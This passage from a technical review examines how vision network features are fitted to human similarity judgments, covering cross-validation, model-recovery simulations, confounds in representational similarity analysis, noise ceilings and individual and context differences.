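| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Various | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

On average, fitting raised the explained variance from 0.37 to 0.68 in tests on new pairs, but only to 0.49 in tests on new images. About 60% of the apparent gain disappeared under the stricter test.

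Holding out pairs is the weaker test because the images in those pairs also appear in the training data. Each of the 120 photographs belongs to 119 pairs, and if a sixth of all pairs are held out for testing, about 99 of those 119 remain for training. If people find one armchair unlike every other piece of furniture, the regression can learn this from the 99 pairs by adjusting the weights of features peculiar to that photograph. It can then predict the other 20 pairs well, but it may do so without learning which features matter to people in general. The regression can't do this when the armchair is missing from the training data.

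Some of the drop may come from having less training data, which makes the weights harder to estimate. Holding out 20 of the 120 images leaves 4,950 pairs for training, while holding out a sixth of the pairs leaves 5,950.

The choice of test also changes how much variance seems left to explain. If the reliability figures describe the averaged ratings, they are the largest share of variance any model could be expected to explain. On new pairs, the fitted network slightly exceeds this limit for furniture and the various objects, which suggests the reliability estimates are a little low. On new images, it explains between 54% and 82% of the reliable variance.

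The weights also depended heavily on the kind of object. Peterson and colleagues applied the weights from each set to the other five, and the network did worse than with no fitting in all 30 combinations. Weights from the animals, for example, explained only 2% of the variance for furniture. But fitting one list of weights to all six sets together raised the explained variance from 30% to 60%.

They also report scores of 0.53 to 0.63 from fitting on five sets and testing on the sixth, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the others. The score for fruits, 0.63, is above the reliability of the fruit ratings, and the score for animals is the lowest of the six, although animals were the easiest set in every other test. This pattern would make sense if each score described the five training sets instead of the one left out.

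A second experiment, with 2,880 people, gives better evidence that the weights capture something general. Peterson and colleagues applied the weights for each kind of object to 120 new photographs of that kind, and had software group the photographs by similarity. Participants then learned the groups by trial and error. They learned groups based on the reweighted features more accurately than groups based on the original features. With older, hand-designed image features, reweighting made the groups harder to learn.

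### Predicting 49 dimensions instead of similarity

Kaniuth, Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity*, fit a regression from a network's features to a more specific target, the 49 numbers that the earlier model of the THINGS choices uses to describe each of the 1,854 images. One of these numbers, for example, is how strongly the image relates to animals. For new photographs, the method first predicts the 49 numbers, then uses them to calculate how often people would keep two photographs together, averaged over possible third images.

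This worked very well for varied objects. A combination of eight networks reached a correlation of 0.90 with new human judgments of 48 objects that were not in THINGS. The method also generally did better than reweighting the features directly, as Kaniuth and Hebart's *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis* does. But on the sets by Peterson and colleagues that each contain one kind of object, the highest correlation was only 0.54, and the method usually did worse than unfitted similarity. The likely reason is again that the THINGS choices rarely require fine distinctions.

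A reviewer of *A high-throughput approach for the efficient prediction of perceived similarity* asked whether the method finds a human-like structure already in the networks or imposes one on them. The reviewer suggested training on an arbitrary similarity structure to see whether the networks could learn that too. The authors replied that they intended the work mainly as a resource, not as evidence of how closely networks match people, and that they would consider a test with shuffled data.

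Peterson and colleagues had run a check of this kind by shuffling the network features. The regression then explained no more than 1% of the variance in the ratings it was tested on, so their procedure couldn't predict human ratings from meaningless numbers. But shuffled features have no systematic relation to the ratings that a regression could learn. It is harder to tell whether one network's features could be fitted to judgments that came from another network.

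### Twenty networks and a known answer

Avitan and Golan tested this with model recovery, a simulation in which the researchers know which model produced the data. They first fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million THINGS choices and tested them on images not used in the fitting. The table shows the percentage of human choices that each of some of these networks matched.

| Network | Unfitted | One weight per unit | 30 mixed features | Full transformation |
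|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 47.8 | 55.8 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| ViT-L/16 classifier | 53.7 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| DINOv2 | 41.3 | 52.8 | 57.2 | 56.5 |
| VGG-19 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9 | 39.9 | 51.2 | 50.7 |
| Average of all 20 | 43.2 | 49.4 | 55.7 | 55.5 |

Fitting helped the weakest networks most, so the range of scores shrank from 17 percentage points to 9. No network was significantly better than all the others after a full transformation. The top two, CLIP and an image classifier, were 0.3 points apart despite their very different training.

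The best score among the fitted networks was 76% of the way from chance to the noise ceiling of 67.8%, though Avitan and Golan describe several of these networks as close to the ceiling. SigLIP 2, the best of ten networks they added later, reached 61.2%, or 81% of the way.

The simulations then replaced the human participants with one of the fitted networks:

1. Adjust the randomness of each fitted network's choices so that its simulated participants are as inconsistent as real people, using the 67.8% ceiling as the target.
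2. Choose one fitted network as the source, and use it to generate answers to a new set of random triples.
3. Discard the transformations and fit all 20 networks, including the source network, to these answers from scratch.
4. Measure how well each network predicts the simulated answers for images that the fitting did not use.
5. Count the simulation as a success if the source network has the highest accuracy.
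6. Repeat this with every network as the source and with 30 random selections of images, for a total of 600 simulations at each size of dataset.

Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. The analysis identified it in less than 20% of simulations with a few thousand training triples, and in less than half with 100,000. Even with 4.2 million triples, nearly as many as in the whole THINGS dataset, the success rate stayed below 80%.

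Avitan and Golan reduced every layer to its first 500 principal components, because layers with more units have larger transformation matrices, which might have given some networks an unfair advantage. The success rate did not improve. With 30 candidate networks instead of 20, it leveled off at about 70%.

The winning network often differed even in type from the network that had produced the data. With the larger set of candidates, the two had the same type of training (with category labels, without labels, or on images and text) in 73.7% of simulations and the same type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) in 70.3%. Picking between the two architectures at random would be right half the time.

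### A network that wins too often

The errors were biased toward CLIP's ResNet-50, which the analysis repeatedly identified as the source when another network had generated the answers. CLIP's ResNet-50 also scored highest on the real human choices, but because of this bias, its score is weak evidence that people's representations resemble CLIP's.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20 networks are equally likely to be the source. Network A wins 95% of the simulations in which it is the source, but also 10% of those in which it isn't. When A wins, the probability that it is the source is

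(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.33

A is probably not the source, even though it is several times more likely to be than the average rival. Four of the 20 real networks ranked worse than second on average for answers they had generated themselves.

To find out why, Avitan and Golan measured how much fitting to human choices had changed each network's dissimilarity matrix. They used one minus the correlation between the matrices before and after fitting, corrected for the dependence among the entries. The change was 0.17 for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 0.21 for the ViT-L/16 classifier, but 0.55 for EfficientNet-B7 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Before fitting, the matrices of different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting moved all of them toward the human judgments, which made them much more alike.

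They then used a regression to predict the source network's lead over each rival. Three properties had a significant effect:

- Sources that had changed a lot during fitting had smaller leads, or lost.
- Rivals that had changed a lot were easier to beat. This effect was about twice as large as the first.
- Sources with a higher effective dimensionality after fitting had smaller leads.

Effective dimensionality measures how many independent directions contribute substantially to the variation in a representation. It equals (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. If four components each have a variance of 4, the effective dimensionality is 4. If their variances are instead 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same but the effective dimensionality is 1.5. After fitting, the effective dimensionality was 16 for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet-B7.

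A likely explanation is that the source network has to relearn its own transformation from a limited number of noisy answers. The penalty favors staying close to the original features, which makes a large transformation harder to learn. Another network that already resembles the human-like target has less to learn. A target with many dimensions also takes more data to learn, so a simpler approximation from another network may do better.

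These causes are tentative because the regression covers only 20 networks, which differ in many ways. When Avitan and Golan used a different measure, intrinsic dimensionality, instead, it had no significant effect, but the two effects of the change in geometry remained.

### Predicting well or telling networks apart

Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with less flexible fitting. Average accuracy on the human choices fell, but the analysis identified the source network more often. Always choosing the method with the highest accuracy therefore tends to mean choosing one that is poor at distinguishing the networks.

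Unfitted scores may still fail to identify the most human-like network, because the source network in each simulation had the same kind of transformation as the candidates. The unfitted simulations therefore assume that people judge similarity exactly as some unfitted network does. If people weight features differently from the networks, a network could get clearly the best unfitted score because it happens to have the right weights, even though it lacks many of the right features.

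A more serious limit of every version of the simulation is that the true source was always among the candidates, whereas human judgments come from a biological system that probably matches none of them. Avitan and Golan therefore describe success in such simulations as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy comparison. If an analysis often fails to identify the true source when it is a candidate, there is little reason to trust the analysis when it isn't. The exact success rates apply only to these networks and this task.

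One remedy is to choose controversial images, on which the networks disagree, because all the fitted networks predict the same choice for many random triples. In simulations by Guo and colleagues, such images made it easier to identify the network that had generated the judgments, although the only thing fitted was the choice of layer. Avitan and Golan also suggest limiting the transformation to forms that are plausible for people, for example by requiring the transformed features to be non-negative so that they can't cancel each other out.

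Researchers can also measure more than overall accuracy. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) first identifies the dimensions of a person's brain responses that recur when the person sees the same images again, then examines which of them a network can predict. The study compared trained networks with networks of the same design that had random weights. In 23 of 29 comparisons, the two networks differed by more than a threshold based on the differences between human brains that predicted the responses about equally well. Researchers could apply the same idea to similarity judgments, for example by checking whether two networks with equal scores capture the same human dimensions.

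### Different features, same dissimilarity matrix

Even without fitting, two systems can have closely matching dissimilarity matrices while using entirely different features of the images, as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) show in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

Their simplest example has two systems that compare points on a plane. One responds to the straight-line distance between two points, and the other to the angle between them as seen from the origin. In one set of points, standing for birds and bicycles, pairs that were far apart also differed in direction, so the two systems' matrices correlated strongly. In a second set, standing for dogs and airplanes, distance and direction were not related in this way, and the correlation between the same two systems' matrices was low.

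The researchers then trained copies of VGG-16 to classify small photographs into ten categories. One copy learned from ordinary photographs, and the others learned from photographs with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. These networks relied entirely on the pixel. They classified photographs perfectly when it was present and were close to chance when it was missing.

For one pixel network, the researchers placed the pixels so that categories close together in the ordinary network had pixels close together in the image. On photographs with the added pixel, this network's matrix agreed with the ordinary network's almost as well as two ordinary networks' matrices agree with each other. Agreement was much lower when pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances. It was also low for all the pixel networks on photographs without the pixel.

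Dujmović and colleagues found the same effect with brain recordings. A network that relied on a small added patch matched activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. In a further test with human brain scans, they placed the pixels without using the brain data. They put the pixels for related categories near each other, with those for animate categories in one part of the image and those for inanimate categories in another. With this placement, the network matched the score of one trained on natural photographs, while random positions for each category gave a lower score.

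The last result makes the problem more plausible for ordinary images. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, texture and color, and all three properties separate them from airplanes. A network that uses texture could therefore produce much the same matrix as a person who uses shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that such mistaken inferences are probable, but acknowledge that their results don't establish whether these confounds explain the scores in existing studies. The pixel networks are not realistic candidates because they fail on any photograph without the pixel.

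Some philosophers would deny that the two systems represent the images differently. On a holist view, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same pattern of similarities have the same representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the pattern changes with the images, as the example of the two sets of points shows. They also argue that the holist view leaves out what many vision scientists want to know, such as whether people recognize an object by its shape or by how its surface reflects light.

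Cross-validation can't solve this problem if the same confound is present in all the images. A network that relies on texture will also predict judgments of new photographs in which texture and shape are correlated. A more informative test separates the two properties, for example with objects that have the shape of one category and the texture of another.

### The case for fitting

The main scientific argument for fitting is that people probably don't give every feature equal weight. Peterson and colleagues compare their fitted weights to attention, which can make some properties of an object count more than others. A network trained on 1,000 varied categories needs features that separate dogs from trucks, but a person comparing two pears can ignore those features. On this view, an unfitted score penalizes a network for lacking weights that even people adopt only for a particular task. Avitan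 and Golan accept that a perfect match without fitting is unlikely even for a network that processes images much as people do.

Weights may also differ between people. Chong and colleagues kept the DreamSim network fixed and fitted 1,792 weights, one per feature, to each person's judgments of 100 images.

The comparison with attention supports some kinds of fitting more than others. Attention can make a feature more or less important, which corresponds to a positive weight for each unit. Peterson and colleagues also allowed negative weights, which make two images less similar when both have a feature strongly. A full transformation goes further and builds new features from the old ones. Attention explains the poor transfer between image sets only if the theory also explains how people choose their weights for each set. Without that explanation, a researcher can fit new weights to every experiment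 without ever testing the theory.

If prediction is the only goal, it doesn't matter much whether the network and people use the same features. A company that wants to replace human ratings of product photographs can choose the fitted network that best predicts ratings of new products. But the test images have to resemble the photographs the company will need rated, because a network fitted to one kind of object can predict judgments of another kind worse than it would without fitting.

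## Differences between people, occasions and contexts

A noise ceiling well below 1 means that people's judgments differ, but it doesn't show why. Some differences are momentary errors, such as a slip of the mouse or a guess between two equally good answers. Others come from changes within a person, who may pay more attention to color one day and shape the next. People may also differ from one another in lasting ways. The usual ceiling counts all these differences as noise, because no single set of predictions can match them all. But a model of one particular person could predict that person's lasting peculiarities, so a ceiling calculated from other people is too low for it.

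### What repeated judgments reveal

Researchers can separate lasting differences from the rest by having the same people judge the same images again. Suppose that a person's standardized judgments in one session have the form

judgments = √a × shared part + √b × personal part + √c × session part

where a + b + c = 1 and the parts are unrelated. The personal part stays the same from session to session, and the session part is new each time. Judgments by two people then correlate at a, and two sessions by one person correlate at a + b, so subtracting one correlation from the other gives b. A perfect model of the shared judgments scores √a against one session, and a perfect model of the individual scores √(a + b).

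The interval between sessions determines which variation counts as a difference between people. If people repeat the task after ten minutes, a passing mood affects both sessions and looks like a lasting trait, whereas after a month its effect counts as noise. Comparing short and long intervals therefore helps to separate momentary errors from slower changes.

In the 2022 face experiment by Jozwik and colleagues, judgments by the same person in two sessions correlated at 0.85, and judgments by different people correlated at 0.80. The difference of 0.05 suggests that lasting personal differences were small. However, the 0.80 may compare each person's average over two sessions rather than single sessions. If so, the 0.05 understates personal differences, because averaging halves the session variance and so raises the correlation between people.

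| | If 0.80 compares single sessions | If 0.80 compares two-session averages |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | 80% | 74% |
| Personal part | 5% | 11% |
| Session part | 15% | 15% |
| Perfect model of the shared judgments | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Perfect model of the individual | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Even the larger estimate doesn't show that people see faces differently. Someone who places most pairs near the top of the screen, or who remembers earlier placements, will also agree more with their own earlier judgments than with other people's.

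The wide range of face pairs, from identical to extremely different, also raises both correlations. In the follow-up with new faces at the same distances and angles, people's judgments correlated at 0.76 to 0.77 with their own earlier judgments of the corresponding old pairs. Much of the agreement in this experiment therefore probably comes from how different the two faces are overall, which makes personal differences hard to detect. A better test would subtract the group average from each person's judgments and check whether the remainder recurs in the next session.

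### Evidence that the differences last

In *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022) had 23 people arrange four examples of each of ten kinds of object by visual similarity. The dissimilarities in each person's arrangement correlated with the average of the others' at 0.54 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.69. Agreement was lower for the most similar pairs (0.64) than for the least similar ones (0.72). Individual differences were stable over time in another group that the researchers tested repeatedly.

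The 23 participants also watched a sequence of these pictures. They pressed one button when a picture repeated exactly and another when a different example of the same kind appeared. They were more likely to mistake one example for another if they had placed the two close together. Each participant's own arrangements predicted their errors and response times better than other people's arrangements did. The differences between people's arrangements were therefore related to how well each person could tell the objects apart, which a habit of arranging pictures in a certain way would not explain.

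Other arrangement data are harder to interpret. *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon*, a study of words, found low agreement between people, medium agreement within a person and high agreement between group averages. According to the study, the differences between people could come from different strategies for the task as well as different mental representations.

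The THINGS odd-one-out judgments show a much larger difference between personal and general ceilings. Hebart and colleagues collected 37,000 triples to measure how consistently people repeat their own choices, and the answers matched 86.3% of the time. If a person's two answers are independent, a model that always gives that person's most likely answer would be right between 86% and 93% of the time. The figure would be 86% if the person were certain about most triples and guessed on the rest, and 93% if the person were equally uncertain about all of them. The best single prediction for everyone is right only about 68% of the time.

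Memory probably accounts for part of this difference, since the repeated triple came only 16 to 20 triples after the original. Hebart and colleagues therefore call 86.3% an upper bound, but still expect models of individual participants to explain much more of the variation.

### A model for each person

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested such models on odd-one-out choices among faces. Every face has eight numbers, which are the same for everyone, and every person has eight positive weights that determine how much each number counts. A small network infers the weights from some of the person's other judgments. On 1,000 triples that 24 people each had judged, the researcher compared three predictions of an individual's choice:

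| Prediction | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| Model with the same weights for everyone | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of about 23 other people | 62.5% |
| Model with personal weights | 64.2% |

The majority vote is the same kind of ceiling as the 67.8% for THINGS, and the personal model exceeds it by 1.7 points. This doesn't prove that the personal model beats every possible general model, because a majority of 23 people slightly underestimates the accuracy of the best single prediction. The personal model's gain of 3.3 points over the model with common weights is clearer evidence that personal information helps.

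Personal weights also helped when the eight numbers came from the features of CLIP, the image–text network. On faces used neither to train the model nor to estimate the weights, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.9%. Letting the model reverse or mix the features for each person gave little or no further improvement in most of the face datasets, which fits the comparison of fitted weights with attention.

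Chong and colleagues studied far fewer people but more varied images. They weighted DreamSim's features separately for each of the eight people who had arranged the 100 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. A penalty kept the weights close to 1, the value that leaves DreamSim unchanged. They fitted the weights on 80 photographs, tested them on the 190 pairs among the other 20, and repeated this with different splits.

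Adapting DreamSim's weights to each person raised the average correlation with that person's own judgments from 0.245 to 0.314, and the score improved for all eight people. Part of this gain may come from correcting errors common to all eight rather than from capturing individual differences, because DreamSim learned from other people's judgments of other images and its weights may have been wrong for these scenes. Fitting the weights to seven people and testing them on the eighth would show how much of the gain comes from these shared corrections.

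### From judgments to models of the brain

Chong and colleagues then asked whether personal differences in judgment carry over to models that predict a person's brain responses to images. Each participant already had such a model, trained on brain scans recorded for about 9,000 photographs. The researchers used DreamSim to estimate the similarity of all 40 million pairs of these photographs. They then trained each brain model further to match these estimates, with a penalty for changing its predictions of brain activity.

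They also compared the eight people with each other, which gave 28 pairs. Some pairs judged similarity more alike than others. The last column of the table shows how closely the similarity between two people's models tracked the similarity between their judgments.

| Model | Correlation with the person's own judgments | Match to differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, general | 0.245 | – |
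| DreamSim, personal | 0.314 | 0.766 |
| Original brain model | 0.192 | −0.026 |
| Brain model trained with general DreamSim | 0.287 | −0.099 |
| Brain model trained with personal DreamSim | 0.377 | 0.508 |

Training with the general DreamSim made the brain models match people's judgments better but didn't capture how people differ. Only training with the personal versions did both. The individual differences came from this training, as there was no sign of them in the brain data. People with similar judgments did not have more similar measured brain responses (correlation −0.19, not significant). After the personal training, the models no longer significantly matched the differences between people's measured responses, and their predictions of brain activity were 9.2% less accurate than the original models' predictions.

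The final score of 0.377 is above 0.344, the lower bound of the noise ceiling that Simkova and colleagues' data imply for eight people arranging these photographs. But that bound applies to a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. The ceiling for a model that makes a separate prediction for each person is higher by an unknown amount, and estimating it would require each person to arrange the photographs again.

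Eight people are too few for precise conclusions about how people differ. The improvement in all eight gives a p-value of 0.008, the smallest the test can produce with eight people (2/2⁸). The 28 pairs of people aren't independent, because each person belongs to seven of them, but even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.508 would run from about 0.17 to 0.74. The researchers allowed for the overlap between pairs in their significance test by shuffling people instead of pairs, but that doesn't make the estimate more precise.

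### When the other images change the judgment

A personal model with one fixed distance per pair can still fail, because the other images in view can change how a person compares two of them. A horse-drawn cart, for example, is a vehicle, has an animal in it and belongs on a farm. Someone might make these three invented choices:

| Images shown | Odd one out | What the choice implies with fixed similarities |
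|---|---|---|
| Cart, canoe, dog | Dog | The cart is more like the canoe than the dog |
| Cart, dog, barn | Barn | The cart is more like the dog than the barn |
| Cart, canoe, barn | Canoe | The cart is more like the barn than the canoe |

Each choice is reasonable, but no fixed set of similarities can produce all three. The cart would have to be more like the canoe than the dog, more like the dog than the barn, and more like the barn than the canoe. Random errors can also produce such a cycle, so only a cycle that recurs when people repeat the choices is evidence that context affects their judgments.

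An odd-one-out ceiling includes effects of context that people share. If seeing the canoe with the cart and the barn leads most people to choose it, the canoe is the majority answer for that triple. A network with fixed similarities could therefore fall short of the ceiling even if those similarities were the best possible. In the THINGS data, this can explain only a small part of the gap. The 66-dimensional model has fixed similarities and predicts 64.1% of choices, which is only about four percentage points below the estimated ceiling.

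Born and colleagues tested whether letting a network's similarities depend on context improves its predictions. Their data came from a task in which people saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to the central one. They turned each trial into six triples, each containing the two chosen images and one of the six rejected images, which they treated as the odd one out. The central image served as the context.

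Their model calculates the similarity of images i and j in context c as

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the images' features after a fitted transformation and A_c is a matrix that a small network calculates from the central image. If the central image is a deer, for example, A_c can give more weight to features related to animals. In one triple with a deer as the context, people's choices grouped a dog with a horse-drawn cart and left out a canoe. The context-sensitive model did the same, while a version without context left out the dog.

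The researchers fitted the models on about a million triples and tested them on 125,710 others. The table shows the percentage of choices each model matched. Muttenthaler and colleagues had already trained the "human-aligned" networks further on simulated human choices.

| Network | Unfitted | Fitted, without context | Fitted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
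| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Adding context improved accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points over the fitted model without it. The gains were 8 to 9 points in a separate statistical comparison. Networks already trained on human similarity judgments gained about as much as the others, so such training had not made context unnecessary.

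However, the gains don't show that context changed how similar the three images looked to people. Participants compared each image with the central image, not with each other. The model without context never receives the central image. If A_c is ccᵀ, where c is the list of the central image's features, the formula becomes (c·xᵢ)(c·xⱼ). When the similarities to the central image are positive, this product is highest for the two images most similar to it. The context-sensitive model could therefore predict the choices from fixed similarities to the central image. A fairer baseline would pick the image least similar to the central one.

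Born and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen images are more like each other than either is like the rejected one, although the original task didn't require this. A direct test would show people the same three images with different context images and ask for the odd one out each time.

### What sets the height of the ceiling

Guo and colleagues explain their noise ceiling by noting that each network makes the same predictions for everyone who sees the same faces. The ceiling limits only models of that kind, so a network could reach it without predicting anything about how people differ.

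Instructions affect the ceiling because they determine which kind of similarity people judge. In *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, two groups made odd-one-out choices about the same pictures. One group had to ignore shape, and the other had to judge only shape. With a vaguer instruction, some people might have used one standard and some the other.

Suppose that half the participants judge by shape and half by type of object, that the two standards are unrelated, and that the judgments of people who use the same standard correlate at 0.60. A perfect model of either group would score √0.60, or 0.77, within that group. The best single model for everyone would score √0.30, or 0.55, because it would have to compromise between the two standards, and it would fit neither group well.

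Agreement also depends on what people are comparing. *Food, mammals, & countries* reports reliabilities of 0.97 for average similarity judgments about mammals, 0.94 for food and 0.87 for countries. A few very easy comparisons can raise agreement, and choosing only closely similar objects can lower it, as in the experiment by Ferko and colleagues.

A noise ceiling also depends on who is in the sample. Higashi found a clear example in ratings of artworks' attractiveness, which reflect taste rather than similarity. In a mostly European sample, personal weights raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.123. The gain was only 0.028 among 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, who rated some of the same artworks. Most of the difference remained when the larger sample was reduced to the size of the smaller one.

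Researchers may not get a more uniform sample by grouping people by age or gender. In the face-similarity data, Higashi could hardly predict a person's age, gender or region of ancestry from the numbers describing their judgments.
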